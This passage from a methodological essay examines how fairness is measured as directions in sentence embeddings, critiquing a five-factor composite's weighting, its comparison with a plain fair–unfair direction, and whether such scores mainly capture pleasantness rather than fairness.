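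The public-benefit pair uses "not" where the others use antonyms, which may have given it less weight. In the paper's first encoder, "responsible" had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "not responsible" but only 0.55 with "irresponsible". If all these vectors have length 1, the difference vector has length 0.76 with "not" and 0.95 with the antonym. A pair with "not" would then unintentionally get about a fifth less weight than one with an antonym.

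Two of the five pairs also concern benefit, so the sum counts twice whatever "it was beneficial" and "it was beneficial to society" have in common. Izzidien and colleagues recognise that their factors overlap and suggest an alternative for future work. One could treat the five directions as the axes of a five-dimensional space, instead of adding them, and find the combination that best reproduces a given test sentence. Any part of the sentence's embedding that the directions can't reproduce would be left as a remainder. This would describe each sentence with five coefficients, but someone would still need a rule for turning these into a judgment of fair or unfair.

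### Two hundred test sentences

Three men aged 24 to 44, all from professional backgrounds, compiled 200 test sentences, half of them fair and half unfair. Typical examples are "the shopkeeper assisted the customer" and "the prisoner murdered the inmate". Three volunteers, two women and one man aged 21 to 40, were then told only to mark each sentence as fair or unfair, and they agreed unanimously on the labels.

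The first encoder was the Universal Sentence Encoder, or USE, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. It represents a sentence with 512 numbers. One version starts by averaging the embeddings of single words and of pairs of neighbouring words, so it keeps little information about word order. Another version is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and takes the whole sentence into account. Izzidien and colleagues discuss the merits of both but don't make clear which produced their scores.

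For comparison, they also built a fair–unfair direction from a single pair, "it was fair" minus "it was unfair". They first tried it on 36 of the sentences, 18 of each kind, and it put 14 on the wrong side. It also ordered the unfair sentences strangely. A sentence about misinforming someone scored −0.087, while one about murder scored −0.024, close to neutral.

Some of the five factors performed poorly on their own. The responsibility direction placed 11 of the 18 unfair sentences on the responsible side, although responsibility was supposed to be the most important factor. The consequence direction placed most of the fair sentences on the side of prison and punishment. The sum of all five directions was considerably more accurate, and Izzidien and colleagues conclude that each factor captures only part of how people perceive fairness.

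A simpler possible explanation is that zero is an unreliable cut-off on such scales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fair sentence scores 0.3 on responsibility and −0.1 on consequence, while an unfair one scores 0.1 and −0.3. With the cut-off at zero, the responsibility direction gets the unfair sentence wrong and the consequence direction gets the fair one wrong. The sums are 0.2 and −0.2, so the combined direction gets both right. But each direction already scored the fair sentence 0.2 above the unfair one, so moving its cut-off would have corrected the error without adding the other direction. The observed errors of the single factors also went opposite ways, so some of the benefit of adding them may come from a better-placed cut-off.

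### The composite against the plain direction

On all 200 sentences, the composite was clearly more accurate than the plain direction. The figures below follow from the published counts of correct and incorrect sentences. (The preprint, *Measuring a Text’s Fairness Dimensions Using Machine Learning* (2021), has slightly different ones.)

| Encoder and direction | Fair sentences correct | Unfair sentences correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
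|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USE, plain fair–unfair | 45 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 71.4 | 45.0 | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| USE, composite | 73 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 88.0 | 73.0 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| SBERT, composite | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| SBERT, plain fair–unfair | Not reported | Not reported | – | – | – | – |

The text of the published study swaps the plain direction's precision and recall, which should be 71.4 and 45.0 respectively. The swap doesn't affect the F1 score, but it changes which kind of error appears more common. The plain direction missed more than half of the fair sentences, but it was right 71 per cent of the time when it called a sentence fair.

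With USE, the composite classified 163 of the 200 sentences correctly and the plain direction 127, a difference too large to be luck. The F1 scores exaggerate this advantage. They are calculated with "fair" as the category to find, so they leave out unfair sentences that a direction classifies correctly, which is where the plain direction did best. If "unfair" is the category to find, the F1 scores are 82.9 for the composite and 69.2 for the plain direction, and the gap shrinks from 25 points to 14. A rule that called every sentence fair would also get an F1 score of 66.7, higher than the plain direction's 55.2, although it would be right only half the time. Accuracy is easier to interpret here because it counts all correctly classified sentences equally, and the gap in accuracy is 18 points.

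The cut-off at zero also put the plain direction at a disadvantage. The plain direction classified 137 of the 200 sentences as unfair when only 100 were, which suggests that its scores were too low overall. The composite was closer, with 117. A better comparison would set each direction's cut-off using a separate group of sentences, or would measure how often a randomly chosen fair sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unfair one, which requires no cut-off. The plain direction would probably do better on either test, but it would still make mistakes, since at least one fair sentence scored as low as sentences correctly classified as unfair.

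The composite also used more sentences than the plain direction, ten rather than two. A direction from a single pair contains a lot that is specific to the words chosen, as Grand and colleagues found with their scales for size and other features. To show that the factors themselves cause the improvement, one would have to compare the composite with an average of five fair–unfair pairs, such as "it was just" minus "it was unjust" and "they treated him fairly" minus "they treated him unfairly".

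### Why "fair" may be a poor guide to fairness

Surprisingly, the word "fair" works less well for finding fair acts than a set of words that don't refer to fairness. Izzidien and colleagues offer two explanations.

One problem with building a fairness direction from the words "fair" and "unfair" is that people use them in many different ways, so the direction gives conflicting results. Putting the words in a sentence doesn't help much, because "it was fair" could still be about the weather or a mediocre exam result, whereas "it was unfair" is almost always a complaint. The difference between the two sentences' embeddings therefore includes the contrast between a casual remark and a complaint, as well as the contrast between fair and unfair treatment.

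The other explanation is that a sentence's score is affected by the contexts in which its words usually appear. The fair sentence with the lowest score was "the man excused the visitor". People usually excuse wrongdoing, so "excused" tends to appear in texts about it, and Izzidien and colleagues suggest that this pulled the sentence towards "unfair". Jentzsch and colleagues had already found the same effect when their method put "exculpate" (to clear someone of blame) among the Don'ts. They noted that exculpating someone isn't bad behaviour in itself, and attributed the result to the word's connection with wrongdoing.

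The two tests thus treat similar acts in opposite ways. A direction that reflects which words tend to appear together is right about "exculpate" according to the verb list but wrong about "excused" according to the volunteers. The tendency that causes errors on the sentences may therefore partly explain the high accuracy on the verbs.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete, and Izzidien and colleagues did not test it. Texts about wrongdoing also contain words such as "harmful", "irresponsible" and "punished", so "excused" should also lower a sentence's score on the composite. Either something else in the composite must offset this, or the association with "unfair" must be particularly strong. Comparing the sentence's scores on all five factors and on the plain direction would help distinguish these possibilities.

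A third possibility is that the plain direction follows the ordinary meaning of "unfair" more closely than the test does. English speakers rarely describe a murder as unfair. They call it evil or horrific, and keep "unfair" for wages, referees, exams and the way parents treat siblings. A volunteer who has to label "the father murdered the boy" as either fair or unfair will choose unfair, but only because "fair" fits even worse. A score near zero for murder would then be a reasonable reflection of how people use the word. The composite may do better on the test because most of the sentences are about helping and hurting, which its factors describe.

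### The result with a better encoder

Izzidien and colleagues repeated the test of the composite with Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a 2019 encoder based on Google's language model BERT. Accuracy rose from 81.5 to 97 per cent, with six of the 200 sentences wrong. The ten factor sentences and the 200 test sentences did not change, so the whole improvement came from the encoder. This gain of 31 sentences was nearly as large as the composite's advantage over the plain direction with USE.

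They attribute the improvement to SBERT's architecture, in which two copies of the same network process a pair of sentences during training. The training task may matter as much. SBERT is trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so it has to distinguish statements from their opposites. That should help any method based on subtracting the embeddings of opposites. USE also had some training of this kind, but alongside several other tasks.

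If this is the reason, SBERT should also improve the plain direction, since "it was fair" and "it was unfair" contradict each other as clearly as any of the five pairs. But the study does not report a result for the plain direction with SBERT. It therefore shows the composite's advantage only for the weaker encoder, on one set of sentences and against one wording of the plain direction.

The missing result would have required only two more SBERT embeddings, for "it was fair" and "it was unfair", because the 200 test sentences were already embedded. If the plain direction had stayed near 64 per cent, the case for building fairness from simpler factors would be much stronger. If it had also reached 97 per cent, the five factors would have been unnecessary for this test, and harder sentences would be needed to test whether they contribute anything.

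## Choosing the weights

Izzidien and colleagues added the directions for their five factors without weighting them. Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, used the same sum with OpenAI embeddings of 1,536 numbers. In an unweighted sum, how much each factor counts depends on the embedding model, so the factors don't necessarily count equally.

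### The weights in a plain sum

Let s be the embedding of a test sentence, v₁ to v₅ the factor directions, and |v| the length of a vector v. In a plain sum, each factor's weight comes from the length of its direction:

cos(s, v₁ + … + v₅) = (|v₁| cos(s, v₁) + … + |v₅| cos(s, v₅)) ÷ |v₁ + … + v₅|

The divisor is the same for every sentence, so it changes neither the signs of the scores nor their order.

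Suppose the responsibility direction has length 1.0 and the benefit direction 0.25, and a sentence scores −0.2 on responsibility and 0.4 on benefit. The plain average of the two scores is 0.1, which would make the sentence mildly fair. Adding the two directions instead weights each score by its direction's length, so responsibility contributes −0.2 and benefit only 0.1. The total is −0.1, and the sentence counts as unfair. The difference in length gives responsibility four times the weight of benefit, even though nobody chose that ratio.

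If the two vectors in a pair each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, their difference has length √(2 − 2c). A difference of length 1.0 therefore corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a difference of length 0.25 to a cosine similarity of 0.97.

Vector lengths differ between encoders, so the same formula gives the factors different weights in USE, SBERT and OpenAI's embeddings. Neither study reports the lengths. Fitz grouped several hundred sentences by their position along the summed vector and found that the fair and unfair ones mostly fell into separate clusters. We can't tell from this whether all five factors contributed to the separation or one long vector accounted for most of it.

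### Equal weights and chosen weights

The simplest fix is to divide each factor direction by its length before adding them together. In the example above, the sentence then scores as fair.

Factors of equal length can still have unequal influence because they overlap. Suppose personal benefit and public benefit have a cosine of 0.8, and both are at right angles to responsibility. If all three have length 1, their sum has a cosine of 0.84 with each benefit direction but only 0.47 with responsibility. If the two benefit directions are first averaged and rescaled to length 1, then added to responsibility, these cosines become 0.67 and 0.71. For the five factors of Izzidien and colleagues, two of which concern benefit, this step probably matters as much as scaling the factors to equal length.

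The spread of a factor's scores also affects its influence on the ranking. If a set of sentences ranges from −0.3 to 0.3 on responsibility but only from −0.05 to 0.05 on joy, responsibility will largely determine the ranking. Dividing each factor's scores by their standard deviation gives the factors equal spread, but a sentence's score then depends on which other sentences are in the set.

Once the factors are on a common scale, a builder can also choose unequal weights on theoretical grounds. Izzidien and colleagues call responsibility the principal factor, which is a reason to weight it more heavily, but their review doesn't say how much more. The estimates from dictator games can't be used to decide this, since they concern generosity rather than fairness. On Deutsch's account, the weights would depend on the setting, with equity weighted more heavily in a sales team and need more heavily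 in a family.

The choice of weights can change which split of the £9,000 bonus comes out as fairer. Suppose the equal split scores 0.6 on equality and −0.2 on proportionality, and the split by work done scores −0.2 on equality and 0.6 on proportionality. The equal split comes out as fairer if equality gets more than half of the total weight, and the split by work done does if equality gets less than half. Choosing the weights openly lets an employee who disagrees see what to object to.

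### Weights fitted to human judgements

Another option is to learn the weights from human judgements. Izzidien and colleagues tried a version of this as their second method. They trained a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each input and a cut-off for the total, on the five cosines for each of their 200 sentences. Compared with the plain sum, this raised the F1 score from 79.8 to 86.2 with USE and from 96.9 to 100 with SBERT.

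The test behind this apparent gain was tiny. The study gives the split between test and training sentences only as "1:7", which leaves between 25 and 29 sentences for testing. If the precision, recall and F1 score are averages over the fair and unfair classes, the USE figures fit a test on 29 sentences with four errors, all of the same kind. (The figures can't belong to a single class, because precision and recall are both 88 but the F1 score is 86.2.) The plain sum was wrong on 18.5 per cent of all sentences, which would be five or six out of 29, so the fitted weights may have corrected only one or two sentences.

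Getting 25 of 29 sentences right gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy of about 68 to 96 per cent, which includes the plain sum's 81.5. The perfect result with SBERT isn't decisive either, because a method with 97 per cent accuracy, which the plain sum had with SBERT, would get all 29 sentences right about 41 per cent of the time. The two F1 scores for USE also aren't quite comparable, since the plain sum's 79.8 is for the fair class alone. The plain sum's average F1 over both classes is 81.4.

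Any real gain from the regression might come from the cut-off rather than the weights. The plain sum used a fixed cut-off of zero, while the regression could learn a better one. With SBERT, the regression could learn little else, because the study first reduced the five scores to their principal components, and one component accounted for 97 per cent of the variation.

Fitting the weights at least involves adjusting only five numbers. Fitting the whole direction instead, as *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) does for properties such as how dangerous an animal is, would mean adjusting 512 numbers in USE. With only 200 labelled sentences, almost any labelling has some direction that fits it perfectly, even one assigned by tossing a coin. That paper also tries a compromise, fitting a direction to the ratings while keeping it close to directions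 built from opposite words. For fairness, the factor directions could replace those built from opposite words, so that a few hundred ratings would adjust the composite without replacing it.

Fitted weights also depend on what people rated and who rated it. A regression trained on sentences about murderers and helpful shopkeepers could give joy a large weight, which would be useless for judging the bonus. Ratings from people who favour equal shares would produce different weights than ratings from people who favour merit. Fitting the weights separately for each group would be more informative than averaging across groups that disagree.

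### What overlap does to the weights

Fitted weights have a further problem when factors overlap, which is easiest to see by rebuilding one vector from others. Let t be a target, such as a sentence's embedding or a separately obtained fairness direction. Let V be a table with one factor direction in each column. We want the weights w for which the weighted sum Vw comes as close as possible to t. At the closest point, the remainder t − Vw is at right angles to every factor, so Vᵀ(t − Vw) = 0. Solving for w gives:

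w = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀt

Here Vᵀt lists the target's dot product with each factor, and VᵀV contains the factors' dot products with one another. Multiplying by the inverse of VᵀV corrects for overlap among the factors. Vw is then the projection of t onto the span of the factors, the set of all their weighted sums. Izzidien and colleagues proposed this projection for future work but did not compute it.

The share of the target that the factors explain is the squared length of the projection divided by the squared length of the target:

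share explained = |Vw|² ÷ |t|²

It is 1 if the factors can rebuild the target exactly and 0 if the target is at right angles to all of them.

Now suppose that responsibility and benefit both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with each other. The target also has length 1. Its dot product with responsibility is 0.60, and the table varies its dot product with benefit:

| Dot product with benefit | Weight of responsibility | Weight of benefit | Share explained |
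|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.667 | −0.083 | 36.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.556 | 0.056 | 36.1% |
| 0.55 | 0.444 | 0.194 | 37.4% |

Rewording a factor sentence could easily change a dot product by 0.05. Here, that is enough to more than triple the weight of benefit or make it negative, even though the target's similarity with benefit is always clearly positive. The share explained stays close to 36 per cent. The two factors are so nearly parallel that weight can shift from one to the other with little effect on the sum. Their combined weight therefore stays at about 0.6 in every row, even when the individual weights change a lot.

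Using the dot products as weights double-counts what the two factors share. In the middle row, it would give 0.6 × responsibility + 0.5 × benefit, a vector of length 1.04. A projection can't be longer than its target, and the correct one here has length 0.60.

Dividing the share explained among the factors doesn't work well either. Responsibility alone explains 36 per cent of the target in the middle row, and adding benefit raises this by only 0.1 points. If we start with benefit, it explains 25 per cent and responsibility adds 11 points. A claim that one factor "accounts for" most of a fairness direction may reflect the order in which someone entered the factors.

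One remedy is to merge factors that are nearly parallel, such as the two kinds of benefit. Another standard remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights by adding a constant to the diagonal of VᵀV. With a constant of 0.2, the weights become 0.40 and 0.15 in the middle row, and 0.35 and 0.225 in the bottom row. The weights then change about half as much between rows as they did without the penalty, and the share explained in the middle row falls only from 36 to 35 per cent. But the penalty reduces the change partly by pulling overlapping factors towards equal weights, so nearly equal weights are then weak evidence that the factors matter equally.

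A more drastic remedy is to change the directions. *ConceptBasis* (2026) removes near-duplicate concepts and then trains the remaining directions towards right angles, so that one concept can't easily replace another when rebuilding a vector. This would make the weights much more stable. The paper points out that rotating the whole set of directions can't reduce their overlap, because rotation preserves the angles between them.

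It is less clear whether removing the overlap between directions would improve a fairness measure, because the overlap may be part of what the words mean. Responsible acts are often beneficial, so a benefit direction at right angles to responsibility would no longer quite represent benefit. In their study of Gemma's embeddings, Kozlowski and colleagues applied an adjustment from earlier work and found that the scores then matched human ratings less well. They concluded that the mild overlap between directions reflects meaning rather than noise.

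### Social class, kept in parts

A builder can also leave the factors as separate scores. Kozlowski and colleagues did this for social class, another composite concept, in *The Geometry of Culture*. They took five parts of class from sociological theory: affluence, employment (owner or worker), status, education and cultivation (refined taste). They trained separate word embeddings on books from each decade of the twentieth century and built a direction for each part by averaging many pairs of antonyms.

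Sociologists disagree about how to weight the parts of class, much as people disagree about how to weight the parts of fairness. Marxists treat ownership as the basis of class. Max Weber separated status from economic position, and Pierre Bourdieu described artists and intellectuals as an elite opposed to the economic one. A single class score could give the same middling value to a poor but cultured poet and a rich but uncultured factory owner, hiding the difference that interested Bourdieu.

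The separate directions had a stable structure. Education and cultivation stayed close together throughout the century and were almost at right angles to employment, while affluence and status were somewhat related both to that pair and to employment. The right weights would also depend on whose texts one used. In general books, being an owner rather than a worker was only weakly associated with affluence, but in sociology journals this association grew much stronger in the second half of the century.

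Education is an example of how overlap between directions can affect their weights in real data. At the start of the twentieth century, the education direction had a weakly positive cosine with affluence, and by the end it was the closest to affluence of all the directions compared. Kozlowski and colleagues predicted the affluence positions of the 50,000 most common words in each decade from their positions on cultivation and education together. The weight of education was slightly negative in the first half of the century and strongly positive by the 1990s.

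The early result has a positive similarity and a negative weight, like the top row of the table. Education was associated with wealth because it was associated with refinement, but of two words equally associated with refinement, the one more associated with education was slightly closer to poverty. Kozlowski and colleagues plausibly suggest that education in that period could imply having to work for a living rather than live on investments. A negative weight describes a factor with the others held fixed, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, a negative weight for joy in a fairness score would not mean that people think joyful events are unfair.

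They also explain why they did not fit weights to survey ratings. They note that weighting the antonym pairs within a direction would necessarily improve the match with a present-day survey. Strictly, this is certain only for the ratings used in the fitting. Their concern is that the right weights probably change over time, and nobody can survey people from 1910. The same concern applies to a fairness score fitted to one kind of dispute and then used on another.

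The study does not show how well a composite of the five parts would perform. In its present-day check, 398 Americans placed 59 items, such as steak, golf and plumbers, on a scale from working class to upper class. The affluence direction alone correlated with these ratings at 0.53 to 0.58 in three sets of embeddings. The gender direction correlated much more strongly with ratings of masculinity and femininity, at 0.76 to 0.90. The difference would make sense if class is more than money, but Kozlowski and colleagues did not test whether adding education or status would raise the correlation.

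In the check, affluence directions made from a single pair of antonyms had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the class ratings, compared with 0.53 for the direction made from all 42 pairs in the same embeddings. Each factor in the 2022 fairness study also comes from a single pair, so adding more pairs may well help more than tuning the weights of noisy factors.

Separate scores are less convenient than a single total when someone has to rank a thousand complaints. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the total under several defensible sets of weights and mark the texts that switch between fair and unfair. In the bonus example, both divisions would be marked, while a sentence about a shopkeeper helping a customer probably would not.

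### Testing a direction against its parts

Building a composite from factors and testing whether fairness is composed of those factors are different tasks, although both use the same algebra. A composite is a weighted sum of its factors, so they always explain 100 per cent of it, even if they are unrelated to fairness. A test needs a fairness direction found without using the factors.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a fairness direction that doesn't depend on a list of factors. It contrasts a model's hidden states for scenarios about fairness with those for scenarios about other moral foundations or ordinary social norms. But this separates fairness from other topics, so a story about a cheat and a story about an honest referee could both lie at the fairness end. The factors here run from good to bad, so the target should run from fair to unfair. One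 could build it by subtracting the average embedding of unfair cases from that of fair ones, using texts that weren't used to choose the factors.

The share explained should be compared with a baseline. For a random target, the expected share is the number of factors divided by the number of dimensions, or about 1 per cent for five factors in USE. This baseline is too easy to beat, because moral concepts tend to have something in common. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) therefore compared directions for moral dilemmas with both relevant and unrelated pairs of moral foundations. The relevant pairs explained about 12 per cent, the unrelated pairs about 4 per cent, and random vectors 0.1 per cent. For fairness, a good comparison would be five evaluative directions with no obvious connection to it, such as beautiful–ugly or tasty–disgusting.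 The number of comparison directions should equal the number of factors, because adding a direction can never lower the share.

A composite can be useful even when its share is modest. The cosine between the best weighted sum and the target is the square root of the share, so a share of 36 per cent gives a cosine of 0.6. How similarly the two directions rank texts depends on how the texts differ. The rankings can be nearly the same if the texts differ mainly in ways that both directions capture, but they may have little in common if the texts differ mainly in merit and none of the factors covers merit.

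This test would have taken little work in 2022, because Izzidien and colleagues already had the plain fair–unfair direction and the five factor directions in USE. They could have projected the fair–unfair direction onto the span of the factor directions to measure how much of the ordinary contrast between "it was fair" and "it was unfair" the factors could reproduce. A high share would have been good evidence for the list of factors, though a low share would have been hard to interpret because "fair" has other meanings.

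### Finding the parts without a list

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) starts with a whole concept and looks for its parts. It collects a model's hidden states for positive and negative examples of the concept, pairs each state with a near neighbour from the other group, and subtracts one from the other. This gives many difference vectors instead of one average. The paper then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a dictionary of directions. These entries are the candidate parts. To find out what each one represents, the paper adds it to the model's hidden states and examines the resulting text. It then filters the candidates.

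For fairness, this could reveal a part that a theoretical list had missed, such as merit. People would still have to judge what the parts are, but at the end instead of the beginning. The dictionary would also depend on the examples, so a collection without disputes about pay would be unlikely to yield a direction for merit.

Another method, SpLiCE, starts with a dictionary of named concepts and rebuilds an embedding from a few of them, using no negative weights. *ConceptBasis* discusses it as a way to interpret CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text. Ruling out negative weights prevents results like the −0.083 for benefit and makes a decomposition easier to read. But it could misdescribe some cases when a factor has two ends, such as sad and joyous. A deserved prison sentence is fair but joyless, so rebuilding its embedding from factor directions may require a negative weight on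 joy. Giving "sad" and "joyous" separate entries would avoid this.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) suggests a reason to be careful about adjusting the weights after finding the parts. It treats the difference between two sets of hidden states as a weighted sum of overlapping concept directions. Each concept direction has a component along the difference and another at right angles to it. The components at right angles must cancel in the full sum, because the sum equals the difference. If someone doubles one weight or drops a concept, those components no longer cancel. Removing joy from a fairness direction could therefore also turn it towards something that joy had been offsetting, so the new direction needs testing from scratch.

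## Checking that the direction measures fairness and not pleasantness

If all the factors measure pleasantness, no set of weights will make them measure fairness. In both fairness studies, every factor pairs something people like with something they dislike, and even "responsible" sounds nicer than "irresponsible". The sums of these factors may therefore mostly measure valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is).

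Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a score measures the concept it is named after. Part of this is discriminant validity, which is how well the score distinguishes that concept from others. A fairness score has discriminant validity with respect to pleasantness if it differs from a pleasantness score when something is fair but unpleasant, or unfair but pleasant. Accuracy on a list of test sentences can't show this unless the list includes such cases.

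### Correlations with sentiment tools

Both studies compared their scores with those from VADER, a sentiment analyser that looks up a text's words in a dictionary of positive and negative terms and combines their ratings into a score between −1 and 1. The sentence study also used a tool based on the language model RoBERTa, which estimates how likely a text is to be negative, neutral or positive.

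| Fairness score | Items | Sentiment tool | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairVec, GloVe | 34 verbs | VADER | 0.85 |
| FairVec, GloVe | 188 verbs | VADER | 0.71 |
| FairVec, Word2Vec | 188 verbs | VADER | 0.66 |
| Composite, USE | 200 sentences | VADER | 0.66 |
| Composite, USE | 200 sentences | RoBERTa | 0.62 |
| Plain fair–unfair, GloVe | 34 verbs | VADER | 0.05 |

Izzidien used VADER to check FairVec's ranking of the verbs. He expected a plausible ranking to correlate with sentiment, but not perfectly, since a perfect correlation would mean that FairVec was just analysing sentiment. Any positive correlation below 1 meets this expectation, so the check could hardly have failed. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020), which uses word embeddings to estimate how morally good or bad a concept seems, also treats agreement with pleasantness ratings as support for its method,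 because morally repulsive ideas should feel unpleasant. That is reasonable, but the same agreement would appear if the method measured only pleasantness.

Fair treatment is usually more pleasant than unfair treatment, so a valid fairness score should correlate somewhat with valence. Human ratings are the best guide to how strong the correlation should be. Suppose some volunteers rated the 200 sentences for fairness and others rated them for pleasantness. If the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.3, a correlation of 0.66 between the composite and VADER would be worrying. If they correlated at 0.95, a correlation of 0.66 would not be worrying, but the sentences would be nearly useless for telling the two concepts apart. Neither study collected pleasantness ratings.

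Based on the averages and standard deviations Izzidien reports, the gap between the Dos and the Don'ts accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in FairVec's scores on the 188 verbs. A tool that recorded only whether a verb was a Do or a Don't would therefore correlate with FairVec at 0.84. VADER's correlation of 0.71 with FairVec could arise because both tools separate the two groups, which a perfect fairness measure would also do. Correlations within the Dos and within the Don'ts would be more informative.

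The plain direction's correlation of 0.05 with valence doesn't show that it measures fairness, because a random direction's correlation would also be close to zero. A fairness score also has to track fairness.

### Four sentences in the composite's defence

Izzidien and colleagues anticipated the objection that their composite might just replicate a sentiment analyser. They reply that it captures dimensions beyond sentiment, citing the correlation of 0.66 and four sentences on which the composite and VADER disagree:

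| Sentence | VADER | RoBERTa, negative | RoBERTa, positive | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The jury convicted the innocent | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.17 |
| The army executed the innocent | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| The man scratched the baby | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| The manager helped the bullied | −0.62 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The composite gets all four right, and VADER gets none right. VADER's mistakes seem to come from gaps in its dictionary. It gives the conviction and the execution the same mildly positive score, apparently because its dictionary rates "innocent" but not "convicted" or "executed". The dictionary has no ratings for any of the words in the sentence about the baby, and it includes "bullied" but not "helped".

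Most readers would find the conviction, the execution and the scratching unpleasant, and the manager's help pleasant, so a perfect measure of pleasantness would agree with the composite on all these sentences. They are evidence that VADER measures pleasantness poorly, but they provide little evidence about what the composite measures. The RoBERTa tool does better, with a clear error only on the manager's help. It rates the execution and the scratching as negative, and the conviction as most likely neutral but more likely negative than positive.

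Their own example of a court convicting a criminal would be a much better test, because it describes a fair act in unpleasant words. But they don't report the composite's score for it, and it is not among the test sentences Izzidien and Stillwell printed in the preprint. The score might well be negative, since "was sent to prison and punished" is at the composite's unfair end. Comparing "The jury convicted the innocent" with "The jury convicted the guilty" would be a simple check. If both scored about −0.17, the score would reflect the word "convicted" and not whether the verdict was just.

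They also argue that the composite is more transparent, because its users know which social dimensions it contains, whereas a sentiment analyser may give the right answer for the wrong reason. But users know only the labels of those dimensions. The dimension defined as "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful" might order sentences by how pleasant they sound, whatever its label.

### How errors lower a correlation

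A correlation of 0.66 would be good evidence of a second concept if both scores were precise. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from what it measures, with the rest coming from error. VADER always gives the same text the same score, but it still has errors in this sense, as its zero for the scratched baby shows. If the errors of two scores are independent, then:

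observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose the composite and VADER measure exactly the same thing, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Their true correlation is 1, but measurement error lowers the expected observed correlation to √0.48, or 0.69. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.66 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.95, so the composite would be almost pure valence. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the true correlation would be 0.73, which leaves much more room for the composite to measure something besides valence. These reliabilities are invented, and neither study estimates the real ones, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

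Izzidien and colleagues already had the scores to calculate the correlation between VADER and the RoBERTa tool on the same 200 sentences, which would have helped show whether the composite measures something other than sentiment. A composite that correlates with each tool at about 0.65 looks like a third sentiment tool if the two tools also correlate with each other at only about 0.65, but it looks different from both if they correlate at 0.9.

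### Five factors or one?

The scores on the five separate factors give further evidence. Izzidien and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on them. This finds the weighted combination of the scores that varies most across the sentences, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the five scores were uncorrelated and equally spread out, each of these combinations, called components, would explain 20 per cent of the variation. With USE, the first component explained 56 per cent, and the next three explained 18, 15 and 8 per cent. With SBERT, the first component explained 97 per cent.

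These percentages are easier to interpret as correlations. If five scores have the same spread and every pair has the same correlation r, the leading component's share is:

(1 + 4r) ÷ 5

A share of 56 per cent then corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between factors, and a share of 97 per cent to a correlation of 0.96. On that reading, a sentence's responsibility score in SBERT is almost interchangeable with its score for joy or punishment. (The study doesn't say whether the scores had equal spread. One factor with a much larger spread than the others could also produce a dominant component.)

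The differences between the factors nearly disappeared with SBERT, yet it classified the sentences much more accurately than the other encoder. This casts doubt on the claim that each factor captures its own part of fairness, because it suggests that the classification depended mostly on the factors' common component. If so, "it was joyous" minus "it was sad" should work nearly as well as the whole composite, given a suitable cut-off. Few people would accept a joy score as a measure of fairness, no matter how many of the 200 sentences it classified correctly.

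We can't tell from a principal component analysis whether the common component is valence, fairness or helpfulness. The result also depends on the sentences. Half of them describe kindness and half describe harm, so almost any five evaluative scores would be correlated, and the factors might be less correlated on a more varied list. The problem extends beyond older encoders. Reblitz-Richardson could not rule out that what probes for different moral foundations share comes from general emotional charge.

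### Evaluation, potency and activity

Psychologists had found a dominant good–bad component long before anyone built word embeddings. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold and ugly–beautiful. Three dimensions summarised the ratings well: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later studies found the same three in many countries.

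Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar structure in the fixed embeddings of language models. In the Gemma models, three components preserved between 40 and 55 per cent of the variation in words' positions on 28 scales. If the scales had been unrelated, three components would have preserved about 11 per cent. The leading component was evaluation, and the bad–good scale was the one most closely related to it in all three sizes of Gemma. Another component resembled activity. Potency didn't clearly reappear, and a contrast between plain, bland things and colourful, spicy ones took its place.

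A fairness direction built from evaluative words will probably measure mostly evaluation unless its builder prevents this. Some overlap is legitimate, since unfair conduct is one of the clearest examples of badness. "Fraud" and "thief" were among the words at the bad end of evaluation in the ratings Kozlowski and colleagues collected from human respondents. But evaluation leaves out most of what a word means. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) points out that someone could know a word's position on Osgood's three dimensions to three decimal places without knowing whether it was a noun or a verb. This loss of meaning may be why FairVec scored gangrene about as low as torture.

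Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, built a direction for valence alone by finding the direction in GloVe vectors that best predicted people's pleasantness ratings for nearly 14,000 English words. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.73. The words nearest the pleasant end included "wonderful", "exquisite" and "celebrate". Those nearest the unpleasant end were mostly about crime and moral condemnation, such as "criminal", "violent", "heinous" and "shameful". This direction would probably separate sentences about murder from sentences about thanking people well, even though it wasn't fitted to any fairness ratings.

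Like valence, arousal and danger are rival explanations. Plisiecki also built a direction for arousal, which runs from calm to excited. "Murder" and "assault" were near its excited end, and "shelf" and "cottage" near its calm end. *Ousiometrics* (2021) argues that power, danger and structure describe the main dimensions of meaning better than valence, arousal and dominance do. Danger would be an even simpler way to sort a list in which most of the unfair acts are violent.

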